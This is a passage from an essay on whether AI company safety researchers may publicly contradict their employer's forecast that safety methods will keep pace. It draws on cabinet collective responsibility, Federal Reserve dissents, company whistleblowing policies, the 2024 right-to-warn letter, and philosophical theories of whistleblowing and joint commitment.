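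The researcher at 25% already commits in Bezos's sense by working hard on the improvement project. Repeating the claim that the methods will keep pace is not part of that work, because the claim is a prediction rather than something to carry out. Bezos described his own doubts about the series to every Amazon shareholder, though he didn't name the show.

Public dissent can still sabotage a decision. If a company has decided to offer a regulator a certain testing scheme, and one of its researchers calls the scheme worthless in a newspaper during the talks, that researcher has hardly committed to the decision. But Bezos recommended quick, lightweight decisions for choices that a company can reverse, as Amazon could by cancelling a series. Publishing a model's weights is different because the company can't get them back.

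### Mistaking one view for inside knowledge

Outsiders might also give an employee's opinion more weight than it deserves. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers who, on average, give its methods a 60% chance of keeping pace, and ten of them put the chance below 20%. If only those ten feel strongly enough to talk to journalists, the public will read that insiders put the chance below 20%. The quotations would be accurate, but readers would get the wrong idea of what the staff think. They might also assume the ten had seen secret test results, when they had read the same papers as everyone else.

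This argument appeals to the public's interest in accurate information, so it is harder to dismiss as corporate self-protection. But silence also misleads people. If all 200 say nothing, the public hears only that the methods will keep pace, and will probably assume that the safety staff believe it, when their average confidence in it is only 60%.

The company is in the best position to keep one pessimist's estimate from misleading outsiders, because it could poll its researchers anonymously and publish the full range of answers. Elon Musk's xAI has promised to survey employees for their views on future developments in AI, such as gains in capability, in a passage of its safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It does not say in that passage that it will publish the answers.

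### The British cabinet

The most developed model of a single public position comes from British government. Under the convention of collective responsibility, ministers may argue freely in private, but once the cabinet has decided, they must all defend the decision in public and vote for it in Parliament, even if they opposed it. This applies even to junior ministers who were not at the meeting. The Ministerial Code, which sets out the standards for ministers, also requires them to keep the discussion private.

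A minister who can't defend government policy is supposed to resign. Robin Cook left the British cabinet in March 2003 because he could not accept collective responsibility for invading Iraq without international agreement or domestic support. He explained his reasons to the House of Commons the night before it voted on the war.

Lord Salisbury argued in 1878 that any cabinet member who does not resign is fully responsible for its decisions, and can't claim afterwards to have gone along reluctantly. Without this convention of collective responsibility, ministers could disown unpopular decisions and keep their jobs, and voters would find it hard to hold anyone to account. The Commons can also bring down the whole government by a vote of no confidence, which gives ministers a reason to stand together.

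Governments can function for a while without a single public position. Harold Wilson in 1975 and David Cameron in 2016 let their ministers campaign on opposite sides of referendums on Europe, and both cabinets otherwise carried on governing.

### Bodies that publish dissent

The Federal Open Market Committee, the part of the Federal Reserve that sets US interest rates, has twelve voting members. After each meeting it announces who voted against the decision and what they wanted instead. In October 2025 it cut rates by a quarter of a percentage point, even though Stephen Miran wanted a cut twice as large and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none, and it reported both dissents the same day.

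Members can also explain their own views in speeches. The committee's rules require them to make clear that they are speaking for themselves and to protect confidential information. They also avoid discussing policy in the days around each meeting.

Many appeal courts publish dissents, and the losing party must still obey the judgment. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only dissenter when the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and in 1954 the court unanimously rejected segregation in public schools. By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps its judges' votes secret, which makes it harder for their home governments to put pressure on them.

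A company's statement about keeping pace is a forecast on which experts reasonably differ, and outsiders who rely on it would benefit from knowing how much those experts disagree. In this respect it is more like the judgements behind an interest-rate decision than like a cabinet policy. A decision to delay a model's release is more like a cabinet policy, because people who opposed it have to help carry it out.

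But an ordinary researcher isn't in the position of a minister or a voting member of the committee. Ministers belong to the body that takes responsibility for the policy, and when one leaves the cabinet, Parliament and the press listen. A company asks for more than the cabinet does if it wants people who had no vote to keep cabinet-style silence and also to leave quietly.

The Federal Reserve's staff economists are a closer comparison, and one that better supports the employer's argument. They brief the rate-setting committee but don't issue dissents from its decisions, although they publish research papers with a notice that the views are their own. The public loses less from their silence because the committee's members disagree openly.

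OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group could do the same. The company's leaders can override the group's advice, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. Publishing the group's votes and reasons, without any trade secrets, would be a smaller step and would make it more reasonable to ask the rest of the staff to keep their disagreements inside the company.

### What companies offer instead

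The channels AI companies offer dissenters are mostly internal. When the right-to-warn letter appeared in June 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios reported. It had opened the hotline that April. In October it became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it replaced that three-page policy with a thirteen-page one.

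The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, had reviewed the older version of OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive at any leading AI company and found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. It investigates misconduct reports, aiming to acknowledge each one within two business days and give an update within 30 days of the report. If a researcher escalates a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may then pass the matter up to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, or conclude that it is a business or policy decision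 which the appropriate people have already considered. OpenAI says that this process is not a formal investigation and that some employees may not be fully satisfied with the result.

The researcher at 25% might learn that the right executives had approved the sentence about keeping pace, but not whether anyone had an answer to their doubts. AIWI found no way to appeal. OpenAI also tells staff they are always free to report concerns to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without notifying the company. The policy lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct. It mentions legal protection for going public only in an appendix for the European Union, where that protection applies in limited circumstances.

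Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three routes: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that the company's published whistleblowing policy covers only such violations, and described the policies for other misconduct as not yet public. Doubting a forecast is not reporting a violation, so the researcher would probably have to use the forum.

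Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, though Google's code of conduct lists channels for concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta has a policy that it shows only to the people it covers, and was still writing a procedure for AI risks when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, up to June 2026. The institute scored each company's arrangements from 0 to 10 on 29 points, giving 0 where it had no information. These are some of its scores:

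| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Explains the right to report to authorities | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Protects responsible disclosure to the media | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports that the company misled evaluators, regulators or the public about risk | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Allows appeals | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
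| Measures whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are rough. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy says its hotline provides this. Google's and Meta's scores also depend partly on their own survey answers. But the row about misleading people matters to a researcher who thinks the company's public statement is wrong, and OpenAI, which has the longest public policy, scored much lower on it than Anthropic, Google or Meta.

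### Whether staff trust these channels

There is little good evidence about how often safety staff at large AI companies keep their concerns to themselves. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% would include people who had only kept quiet about a doubtful performance figure. The survey also covered AI workers in general, a much broader group than the safety staff of a few large companies.

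*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes company insiders. One knew little about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The campaign chose these quotations, so they can't show how common such worries are.

Homewood and colleagues cite studies from other industries in which employees held back because they feared retaliation or thought nothing would change. They also cite a study in which groups behaved dishonestly when members shared a reward. They suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be that sort of reward at an AI company, where many employees own shares.

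AIWI warns insiders that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers start by telling someone at work, so people who report internally would make up most of the cases even if doing so were no riskier than going outside. The figure alone is therefore not a reason to avoid internal channels.

AIWI has set up an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, about what stops them from speaking up. The companies could collect better figures themselves. The Future of Life Institute suggests, as good practice, an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

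## The argument for speaking out: the 2024 right-to-warn letter and the ethics of whistleblowing

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), arguing that internal channels were not enough. They asked companies not to punish staff who warn outsiders about risks, even when staff reveal confidential information as a last resort. The letter makes requests of companies, so it doesn't settle when an employee may or must speak out. Philosophers have debated that question since the early 1980s, mostly about engineers and dangerous products.

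### Who signed, and why

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Nanda was therefore the only current employee to sign openly. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

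In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Nanda reported having nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, a previous employer, and wanted to make clear that the right-to-warn letter was not only about OpenAI.

The signers argue that AI companies know things outsiders don't, such as what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the signers did not believe that specially designed corporate structures would change that. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising their concerns with anyone except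 the company that may be ignoring them.

The signers thought ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow to help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. An employee who thinks a company is about to release a dangerous model may have no crime to report. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer representing Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free, made the same point.

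This argument requires only that insiders know things the public needs to know, not that the signers are right about how dangerous AI is. It therefore supports reporting facts better than voicing opinions. A researcher whose 25% estimate rests on published papers has little information that outsiders lack. But the point about incentives also applies to opinions. A company chooses which forecasts to publish and profits from optimistic ones, so the public can't assume that the published forecasts are typical of what its experts think.

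### The four principles

The signers asked companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, which protects opinions, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits an employee had already earned. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements of this kind.

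The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They could use it to report a doubt or a secret test result. Confidential information could then reach qualified outsiders without going to the press.

The third principle is the one that covers the researcher at 25%. Under it, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property were appropriately protected. Staff would not have to try internal channels first.

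Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that nobody should reveal more than necessary, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go public.

These principles go beyond moral permission. Even if an employee does nothing wrong by speaking out, the employer might still be entitled to dismiss them for it, and the signers wanted companies to give up that option.

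### How companies and critics responded

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios, it also pointed to its anonymous hotline and to a safety and security committee made up of board members and the company's safety leaders. The reply was receptive to open criticism but did not address the request about confidential information. A Google spokesman declined to comment to *The New York Times*.

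Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but called the letter's version "obviously crazy" because it would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". Confidential information from a leading AI company can be dangerous in the wrong hands. Achiam would have supported a narrower request that covered discussions of risk without any confidential material.

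Achiam also argued that the letter would damage trust. He said people at these companies had always been free to voice worries about AI in public, with their leaders' support, provided they kept company secrets. If safety researchers announced that they might "scuttle" a launch or criticise it afterwards whenever they felt morally obliged to, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought out Askell's view on ethical concerns before launches they knew it could delay or stop, because they trusted Askell to be reasonable. This is a good answer about objections that stay inside the company, but it doesn't quite address Achiam's worry about colleagues who might later reveal what they heard in the meeting.

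Staff were probably also less free to criticise than Achiam believed. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that many researchers felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. Besides confidentiality agreements, Barnes mentioned informal pressures, such as a company losing enthusiasm for joint research or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, although it contained no secrets. They may have expected trouble only because of the fourth principle, but that would still mean they thought it risky to propose a policy in public.

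Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, gave an example that Achiam's narrower request would not cover. OpenAI had published a framework for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and Hilton thought the framework was thorough. But if the testing team doesn't get enough time to finish the tests, outsiders can't tell that the company has broken its commitment. An employee who tells them is disclosing confidential information, even though a testing schedule is hardly a valuable trade secret.

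The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate process if one existed, so "carte blanche" also overstates what they wanted. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both signed, explained that the aim was to get companies to create such a process. A company that did so would rarely have to tolerate a public disclosure. European law already has a similar last resort for breaches of EU law. OpenAI notes in the European appendix to its policy on raising concerns that the law may protect someone who goes public after reporting a concern and getting no appropriate response in time.

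Achiam's objection is stronger against the wording of the fourth principle, which sets no minimum for the seriousness of the risk or the quality of the evidence. As written, it would protect someone who published a confidential document about a minor risk, even if the internal process had failed only in the sense that the company disagreed with them.

Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but that the fourth went too far. He thought no company could credibly promise not to retaliate over leaks, and that the threat of leaks would do a lot of harm. If the danger is serious enough, an employee should break the rules and take the consequences. Companies might still dismiss such people but should at least agree not to sue or blacklist them. The risk of dismissal would discourage frivolous leaks, but it would also mean that a wealthy researcher could afford to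 give a warning that a colleague with a mortgage and no vested equity could not.

OpenAI has since accepted part of the signers' case. Its current policy lets staff raise any good-faith concern that its technology could harm people, including "gaps in alignment", even if no one has broken a rule. But the main policy covers only people who work for OpenAI now, though the European appendix adds former employees. It also lists only government bodies as outside authorities, so it offers no route to the independent expert organisation the signers wanted.

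The worry about secrets has persisted. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) says executives rightly fear that staff might release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had used the same argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections.

### De George: preventing serious harm

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the most widely taught conditions for whistleblowing in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the original wording. An engineer or other worker in a large company may go public with information about a product's safety if:

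1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
2. the worker has told their superiors about the concern; and
3. the worker got no satisfaction from them and has exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board of directors.

For the worker to be morally obliged to go public, De George thought two more conditions had to hold:

4. the worker has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the worker is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
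5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

De George later relaxed some of these conditions. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a set of teaching materials, gives a 1990 version in which the first condition requires only a "substantial threat" of serious harm and the fifth requires only a reasonable chance of success.

De George assumed that employees owe their company some loyalty, which these conditions balance against the duty to prevent serious harm. Going public therefore needs a justification, and preventing such harm can provide one. Trying internal channels first gives the company a chance to fix the problem without the damage of a public dispute.

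The last two conditions reflect the hardship whistleblowers face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* gives the example of Tyler Shultz, who reported in 2015 that the blood-testing company Theranos was deceiving people about its products. The company's lawyers pursued Shultz and his family, costing the family hundreds of thousands of dollars. People aren't normally obliged to make such large sacrifices for others, and demanding one would be especially harsh if it was unlikely to achieve anything.

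Whistleblowers often seem to follow the advice to try internal channels first. *Call on AI Companies* cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that three-quarters of its whistleblower award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisation. These recipients may not be typical, because their information proved useful. But a journalist writing in Transformer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, found that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the media or legislators.

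The signers of the 2024 letter would let an employee go straight to the public if no adequate anonymous process existed, but De George would still require the employee to go to the board first. Adding De George's first condition to the letter's fourth principle would meet much of Achiam's objection, because the principle would then protect only disclosures about serious harm. Adding the fourth condition as well would limit protection to employees with documents to back them up. That might be too strict, since the documents that prove a danger are often the ones an employee can't lawfully take home.

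### Davis: avoiding complicity

Michael Davis, another philosopher, thought this standard theory did not fit what whistleblowers do. His *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) sets out three problems, one of which is the burden the theory places on whistleblowers. The theory treats them rather like bystanders who can prevent an accident, but morality doesn't usually require bystanders to give up their careers.

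Another problem is that there is often no harm left to prevent. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had argued against launching the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. After Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven, Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. Most people regard his testimony as a classic case of whistleblowing, but it came too late to save the crew. The third problem is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, so a theory that required a good chance of success would rarely oblige anyone to speak.

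Defenders of the standard theory have replied that Davis misreads both the theory and the cases. For instance, Boisjoly's testimony could have helped prevent the next accident, and a false official record of the first one would itself have been a harm.

Davis's alternative is that whistleblowers speak out to avoid being complicit in wrongdoing. On this theory, employees must reveal what they know to the public, or to someone suitable who represents it, when all of the following are true:

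- what they would reveal comes from their work for the organisation;
- they belong to it voluntarily;
- they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- they believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong if they don't reveal what they know;
- they are justified in both beliefs; and
- both beliefs are true.

Boisjoly meets these conditions if, as Davis thought, keeping quiet would have made him part of an effort to leave a false record of the launch decision. It doesn't matter that the crew were already dead. Davis also doesn't require the employee to have proof that would convince a stranger, or to expect to succeed. He sets no separate condition about internal channels, but an employee who can end the wrong by telling a manager does not need to tell the public.

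The theory also explains the burden better, because people generally accept that a person may have to sacrifice more to avoid doing serious wrong than to prevent someone else from doing it.

The main weakness of Davis's theory is that it covers only people who still work for the organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who revealed surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Eight of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter had already left the company they were listed under, so the theory would not have obliged them to speak out. De George's conditions can apply to former employees as well as current ones.

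A more recent paper, *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, extends complicity to silence. It argues that people have obligations to one another to speak up when they deliberate about what to do, and that someone who fails to do so can be complicit in the wrong that follows. Its example is a university teacher who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students and doesn't report it, though the teacher's own work contributes nothing to the harassment. For a safety researcher, such an obligation would apply most clearly in the meeting where the company decides what to publish, since an objection there could still change the decision.

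### What the researcher at 25% may say

Both theories were made for insiders with evidence of harm or wrongdoing. The researcher has only a probability about the future.

Giving a journalist that estimate may not be whistleblowing. The term usually refers to an insider revealing non-public information about illegal or immoral activity. The researcher is an insider but has revealed no such information and accused nobody of wrongdoing. De George's three conditions for permissible whistleblowing are therefore stricter than this case requires, because they are partly meant to justify a breach of confidence, and the researcher hasn't committed one. The researcher may still owe colleagues silence for a reason outside the ethics of whistleblowing, such as a joint commitment of the kind Gilbert describes.

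The researcher can probably meet the conditions anyway. The 75% figure is the chance that the methods will fall behind, not the chance of catastrophe. If the researcher thinks falling behind would carry a one in ten chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5%. De George's 1981 wording, about harm a product "will" do, doesn't fit a risk of that size, but the later wording about a substantial threat clearly does.

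The researcher can also raise the doubt with managers and then with the board. These channels work less well for a forecast than for a faulty part, because there may be nothing to fix. A researcher who is told only that the right people have already considered the doubt has done what De George asks, even if the process took only a few weeks and changed nobody's mind.

William Saunders, one of the letter's signers, told the Senate much the same after resigning from OpenAI. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but added that "I and other employees who resigned doubt they will be ready in time". He also testified that for long periods, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Unlike his opinion about the company's future readiness, this disclosure concerned past conditions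 that investigators could check against the company's records.

### Whether the researcher must speak

The difference between Saunders's two statements matters most for De George's fourth condition. Records could convince an impartial observer that the security holes existed. It is hard to see what would convince the same observer that 25% is the right estimate when equally qualified colleagues say 60% or 80%, and the observer would more likely conclude that nobody knows the right number.

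The researcher could more easily show that the company's statement is overconfident, for instance with an internal survey in which safety staff gave the methods an average 60% chance of working. But publishing the survey would be a disclosure that needs its own justification.

De George's fifth condition is even harder to meet. Governments and the public have already heard many warnings about AI, and one more researcher's estimate is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. So on De George's account the researcher is permitted to speak but not obliged to.

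This conclusion depends on how much an employee would suffer for speaking out. De George demands strong evidence that whistleblowing will succeed because whistleblowers usually suffer badly for it. Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, was still working at Anthropic when he published doubts about whether voluntary policies could keep risks low. Where an employer tolerates such doubts, speaking out may take only an afternoon's writing, and a much smaller chance of doing good could be enough to make it a duty.

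On Davis's theory, whether the researcher has a duty to speak publicly depends on whether the company is doing something seriously wrong. Suppose its leaders have heard the researcher's arguments but still believe the sentence they publish. An honest mistake about a hard question is not normally serious wrongdoing, so the researcher would have no such duty even if the leaders were wrong.

Suppose the leaders privately share the researcher's doubts but use the sentence to persuade legislators that no new law is needed. They are then deceiving legislators on a matter of public safety. This is wrong even if the methods do keep pace, so the researcher doesn't have to wait to see whether the forecast was right.

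Some researchers would say that a company does serious wrong by building such systems at these odds, even if it is honest about them. Saunders thought that when an organisation's technology imposes significant risks on everyone, the public must help decide how to avoid or minimise them. On that view, even honest leaders are doing wrong. But if the company has published the odds, a researcher has little left to reveal, and would remedy any complicity by no longer working on the systems.

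The researcher's duty depends on how their work contributes to the deception. If the company asks the researcher to present the sentence to legislators, refusing may be enough to avoid complicity. But if the company cites the researcher's published results as its evidence that the methods will keep pace, the researcher's work still contributes even if they refuse to attend the meeting. The legislators will believe the sentence partly because of those results, until the researcher tells them that the results don't support it.

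## Whether employees are parties to the company's position

Under Gilbert's theory, employees who contradict the company's sentence about keeping pace break a joint commitment only if they joined in committing the company to it, though contradicting it might be wrong for other reasons. The argument for silence therefore depends on ordinary staff being parties to the company's position, and most of them had no part in writing it.

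### Expressing readiness

In Gilbert's basic case, people become parties to a view by openly expressing readiness for it to stand as theirs, and they can do so informally. Gilbert and Pilchman describe a philosophy department's weekly meeting. After many hours, one professor says the meeting has gone on long enough, and the others murmur their assent. They now collectively believe this, though nobody proposed a vote.

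Some people at an AI company approve its official positions before they are published. If eight people review a draft which says that the company's methods will keep pace, and each of them says it looks fine, those eight are parties to that position. It is hard to find any similar act of approval by the several thousand other employees. Most of them would first see the statement when the company published it, if they saw it at all.

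Employees might still have expressed readiness through their conduct. In a review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation*, Lefkowitz explains that actions can express readiness if the background makes them intelligible that way, and that this may take a series of actions over time. Gilbert needs this point because she argues that the people of a country can be jointly committed to upholding its political institutions, though most of them never meet.

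Gilbert sets four conditions for such a large population. The members must share a conception of who they are, such as "Americans" or "people living on the island". They must all be ready to make the commitment with all the others, they must have expressed that readiness under the shared description, and their readiness must be common knowledge. Gilbert treats it as an empirical question whether any actual population meets these conditions.

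Employees easily meet the condition about a shared conception, since they know they all work for the same company. The other conditions are harder to meet. Coming to work and writing code doesn't express readiness to believe anything about safety methods, because people do the same at companies whose forecasts they think are silly. Working on the improvement project doesn't express it either, since the researcher at 25% chose that project without believing the sentence.

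Silence after an announcement is a slightly better candidate. Suppose the chief executive tells 3,000 people on a video call that the methods will keep pace, asks for objections and hears none. If everyone understood that staying silent meant joining in the view, silence could express readiness to join. But people have other reasons, such as boredom, to stay quiet on a call that size. And where researchers circulate essays arguing that alignment remains unsolved, as Evan Hubinger did at Anthropic, nobody can safely treat silence as agreement.

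### Whether a job contract lets leaders commit the staff

Under Gilbert's theory, staff could also become parties to the company's position by jointly committing to believe as a body whatever their leader expresses belief in, at least in a particular context. In Gilbert and Pilchman's example, the leader says "Eating meat is wrong", and every member is at once committed to that view, possibly without knowing its content. If Anthropic's staff had made such a commitment, an employee who was on holiday when the company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" would have become a party to the new belief while away.

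Gilbert and Pilchman set these authorising commitments aside as special cases, though perhaps common ones. They don't discuss whether a job contract creates such a commitment.

There is a reasonable case that joining a company makes employees parties to its position. Anyone who joins a large company knows that its executives and press office will speak for it, on subjects that nobody could list in advance. New staff accept this by taking the job, and they know that their colleagues have accepted it too. De Ridder (2022), in *Group belief reconceived*, requires members to endorse the procedure by which their group forms its views, but thinks that becoming a member can be enough when people understand membership that way. Similarly, in Gilbert's political theory, citizens can be jointly committed to doing what an officeholder commands without reviewing each command. Staff often talk as though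 they had accepted such an arrangement, as when a salesperson tells a customer "we think our models are safe" without consulting any colleagues.

The case against counting employees as parties to the company's position starts from the employment contract, which each employee makes with the company and not with the other employees. If the contract creates a joint commitment, it is between the employee and the employer, so the employer could complain of a breach or waive it, but a colleague could not. The argument for silence, however, was meant to show that staff owe silence to their colleagues. They might owe it because of some further understanding among themselves, but a contract with the employer is poor evidence of one.

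A contract also mostly lets managers direct people's work. They can tell a researcher what to test and decide what the company announces, but that doesn't mean the researcher has agreed to believe anything as part of a group. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) lists individual acquiescence and authorising a voice among five elements of group agency. An employee could go along with the company's plans and accept that somebody else speaks for it, but still regard what that person says as the company's view and not "ours".

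*Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups* (Heim 2015) gives the example of friends who order a large pizza together. They owe the restaurant the full price, and each of them owes the others a fair share. If one friend pays too little, the others can complain to her, but the waiter can't as long as the bill gets paid. Similarly, a company that tells the public its methods will keep pace becomes answerable to the public for that statement, but what its employees owe one another is a separate matter.

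According to Lefkowitz, Gilbert also requires that people entering a joint commitment know it will have consequences such as owing certain conduct to the others. Few applicants reading an offer letter would think that accepting the job would mean owing it to future colleagues not to contradict forecasts the company had yet to make. A company could state this duty in a signed promise, but then the duty would come from the promise, and membership would add little.

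The case for an authorising commitment is strongest for people whose job is to present the company's position. A press officer knows from the start that the job is largely to say "we believe" on the company's behalf. It would be strange for a safety researcher to authorise the same thing, because the company hires safety researchers to find out whether its methods work.

### Members who set the view and members who go along

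Raimo Tuomela, whose theory is close to Gilbert's, distinguished between operative and non-operative members of a group. Operative members have the authority to settle the group's view, as a board of directors might settle what a company believes. As de Ridder describes the account, operative members must meet conditions equivalent to Gilbert's, while non-operative members tacitly accept the resulting view "or at least ought to do so".

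This explains how a company can hold a position that most of its staff had no part in forming, but it also weakens the argument for silence. De Ridder's own short statement of the joint-commitment account requires only the operative members to be jointly committed, so the company could believe the sentence about keeping pace without any ordinary employee being a party to it. On Tuomela's version, ordinary employees "ought to" accept the position, but this assumes an obligation that needs an argument. An engineer's obligation to accept the board's view would have to come from something else, such as a promise or the value of the common project.

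The problem is easiest to see when leaders adopt a view for bad reasons. Jennifer Lackey describes a case in which BP's executives, criticised for spraying toxic dispersants after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, jointly accept that the dispersants are safe. They do this to protect the company's money and reputation, with no regard for whether the claim is true. De Ridder would deny that the company believes it, because he requires the operative members to think their procedure is likely to lead to true views. Gilbert has no such requirement, so on her account the executives would owe it to one another to keep to the view. But it would be odd if a chemist elsewhere in the company, whom nobody consulted, owed them the same thing.

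Someone can be an operative member on one subject and not on another. The researchers who assess a model's risks and write the company's report on them may help settle its position on those risks, even if they have no say over the sentence about keeping pace.

### Companies of thousands

K. Brad Wray argues that research teams can have beliefs beyond those of their members but that whole scientific communities cannot. As Andersen explains, Wray relies on the sociologist Émile Durkheim's distinction between organic and mechanical solidarity. A group has organic solidarity when its members depend on one another's work, like the parts of an organism, and organise themselves to advance a goal. It has mechanical solidarity when similar thoughts and attitudes hold it together. Wray thinks that only groups with organic solidarity can have beliefs of their own, and that scientific specialties lack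 it.

By this test, an AI company is more like a huge research team than a small scientific field, because its engineers, lawyers and security staff depend on one another and managers organise them around common goals. So a company of 5,000 people could have a view of its own even if a field of 500 could not. But Wray's test is about whether a group can have a view, and a company could have one through its executives alone.

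AI companies want a common position to show regulators and investors, which gives them a motive for joint commitment that Andersen finds missing in most of science. But this motive applies mainly to the people who deal with regulators and investors. Even an engineer who owns shares and wants the company to look united may have done nothing to become a party to that commitment.

The philosopher Kristina Rolin suggests a different motive, which might apply to ordinary staff. Scientists often use background assumptions that they lack the expertise to defend. If the whole community is jointly committed to those assumptions, the relevant experts must defend them against appropriate challenges, and everyone else can responsibly rely on them. Engineers who can't evaluate safety methods might welcome this arrangement with the safety team. But it would do little to justify silence from the researcher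 at 25%, who is one of the experts. An expert who can no longer defend an assumption seems obliged to tell the people who rely on it. Andersen doubts that all the members of a community would commit themselves to a mere assumption, and finds it unclear how they would choose which assumptions to commit to.

Andersen thinks that the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, like the 1994 consensus statement on ulcers, may express the view of a large community. The society's ethics committee drafted the code, and a council of about 100 elected delegates approved it. The committee also takes members' comments into account when it considers revisions. For the ulcer statement, Andersen relies on the panel's relative neutrality, the diversity of the speakers and the chance for community members to be heard. A company would have little basis for saying that its staff were parties to a safety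 statement that five executives wrote in a week. It could say so much more plausibly if the drafting involved elected researchers and a period for comments.

Even a small team's commitment may not last. Andersen and Hanne Andersen argue that a change in circumstances can allow someone to depart from a joint commitment without risking a rebuke. A safety team might agree to stand behind the company's sentence, then get test results so bad that nobody would blame a member for dropping it.

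### Assent under pressure

Some employees say yes only because saying no looks risky. Suppose that a week before deciding on bonuses, a manager asks everyone at a meeting whether they are comfortable with the sentence, and the researcher nods. Gilbert holds that such pressure doesn't stop a joint commitment from forming.

Gilbert's own example is much more extreme. Jack surprises Carol while she is robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Gilbert agrees that Jack isn't morally required to keep the promise and that Carol wouldn't be morally justified in rebuking him for breaking it. Still, Carol is in a position to rebuke him by citing his promise, and Gilbert concludes that Jack has an obligation of some kind.

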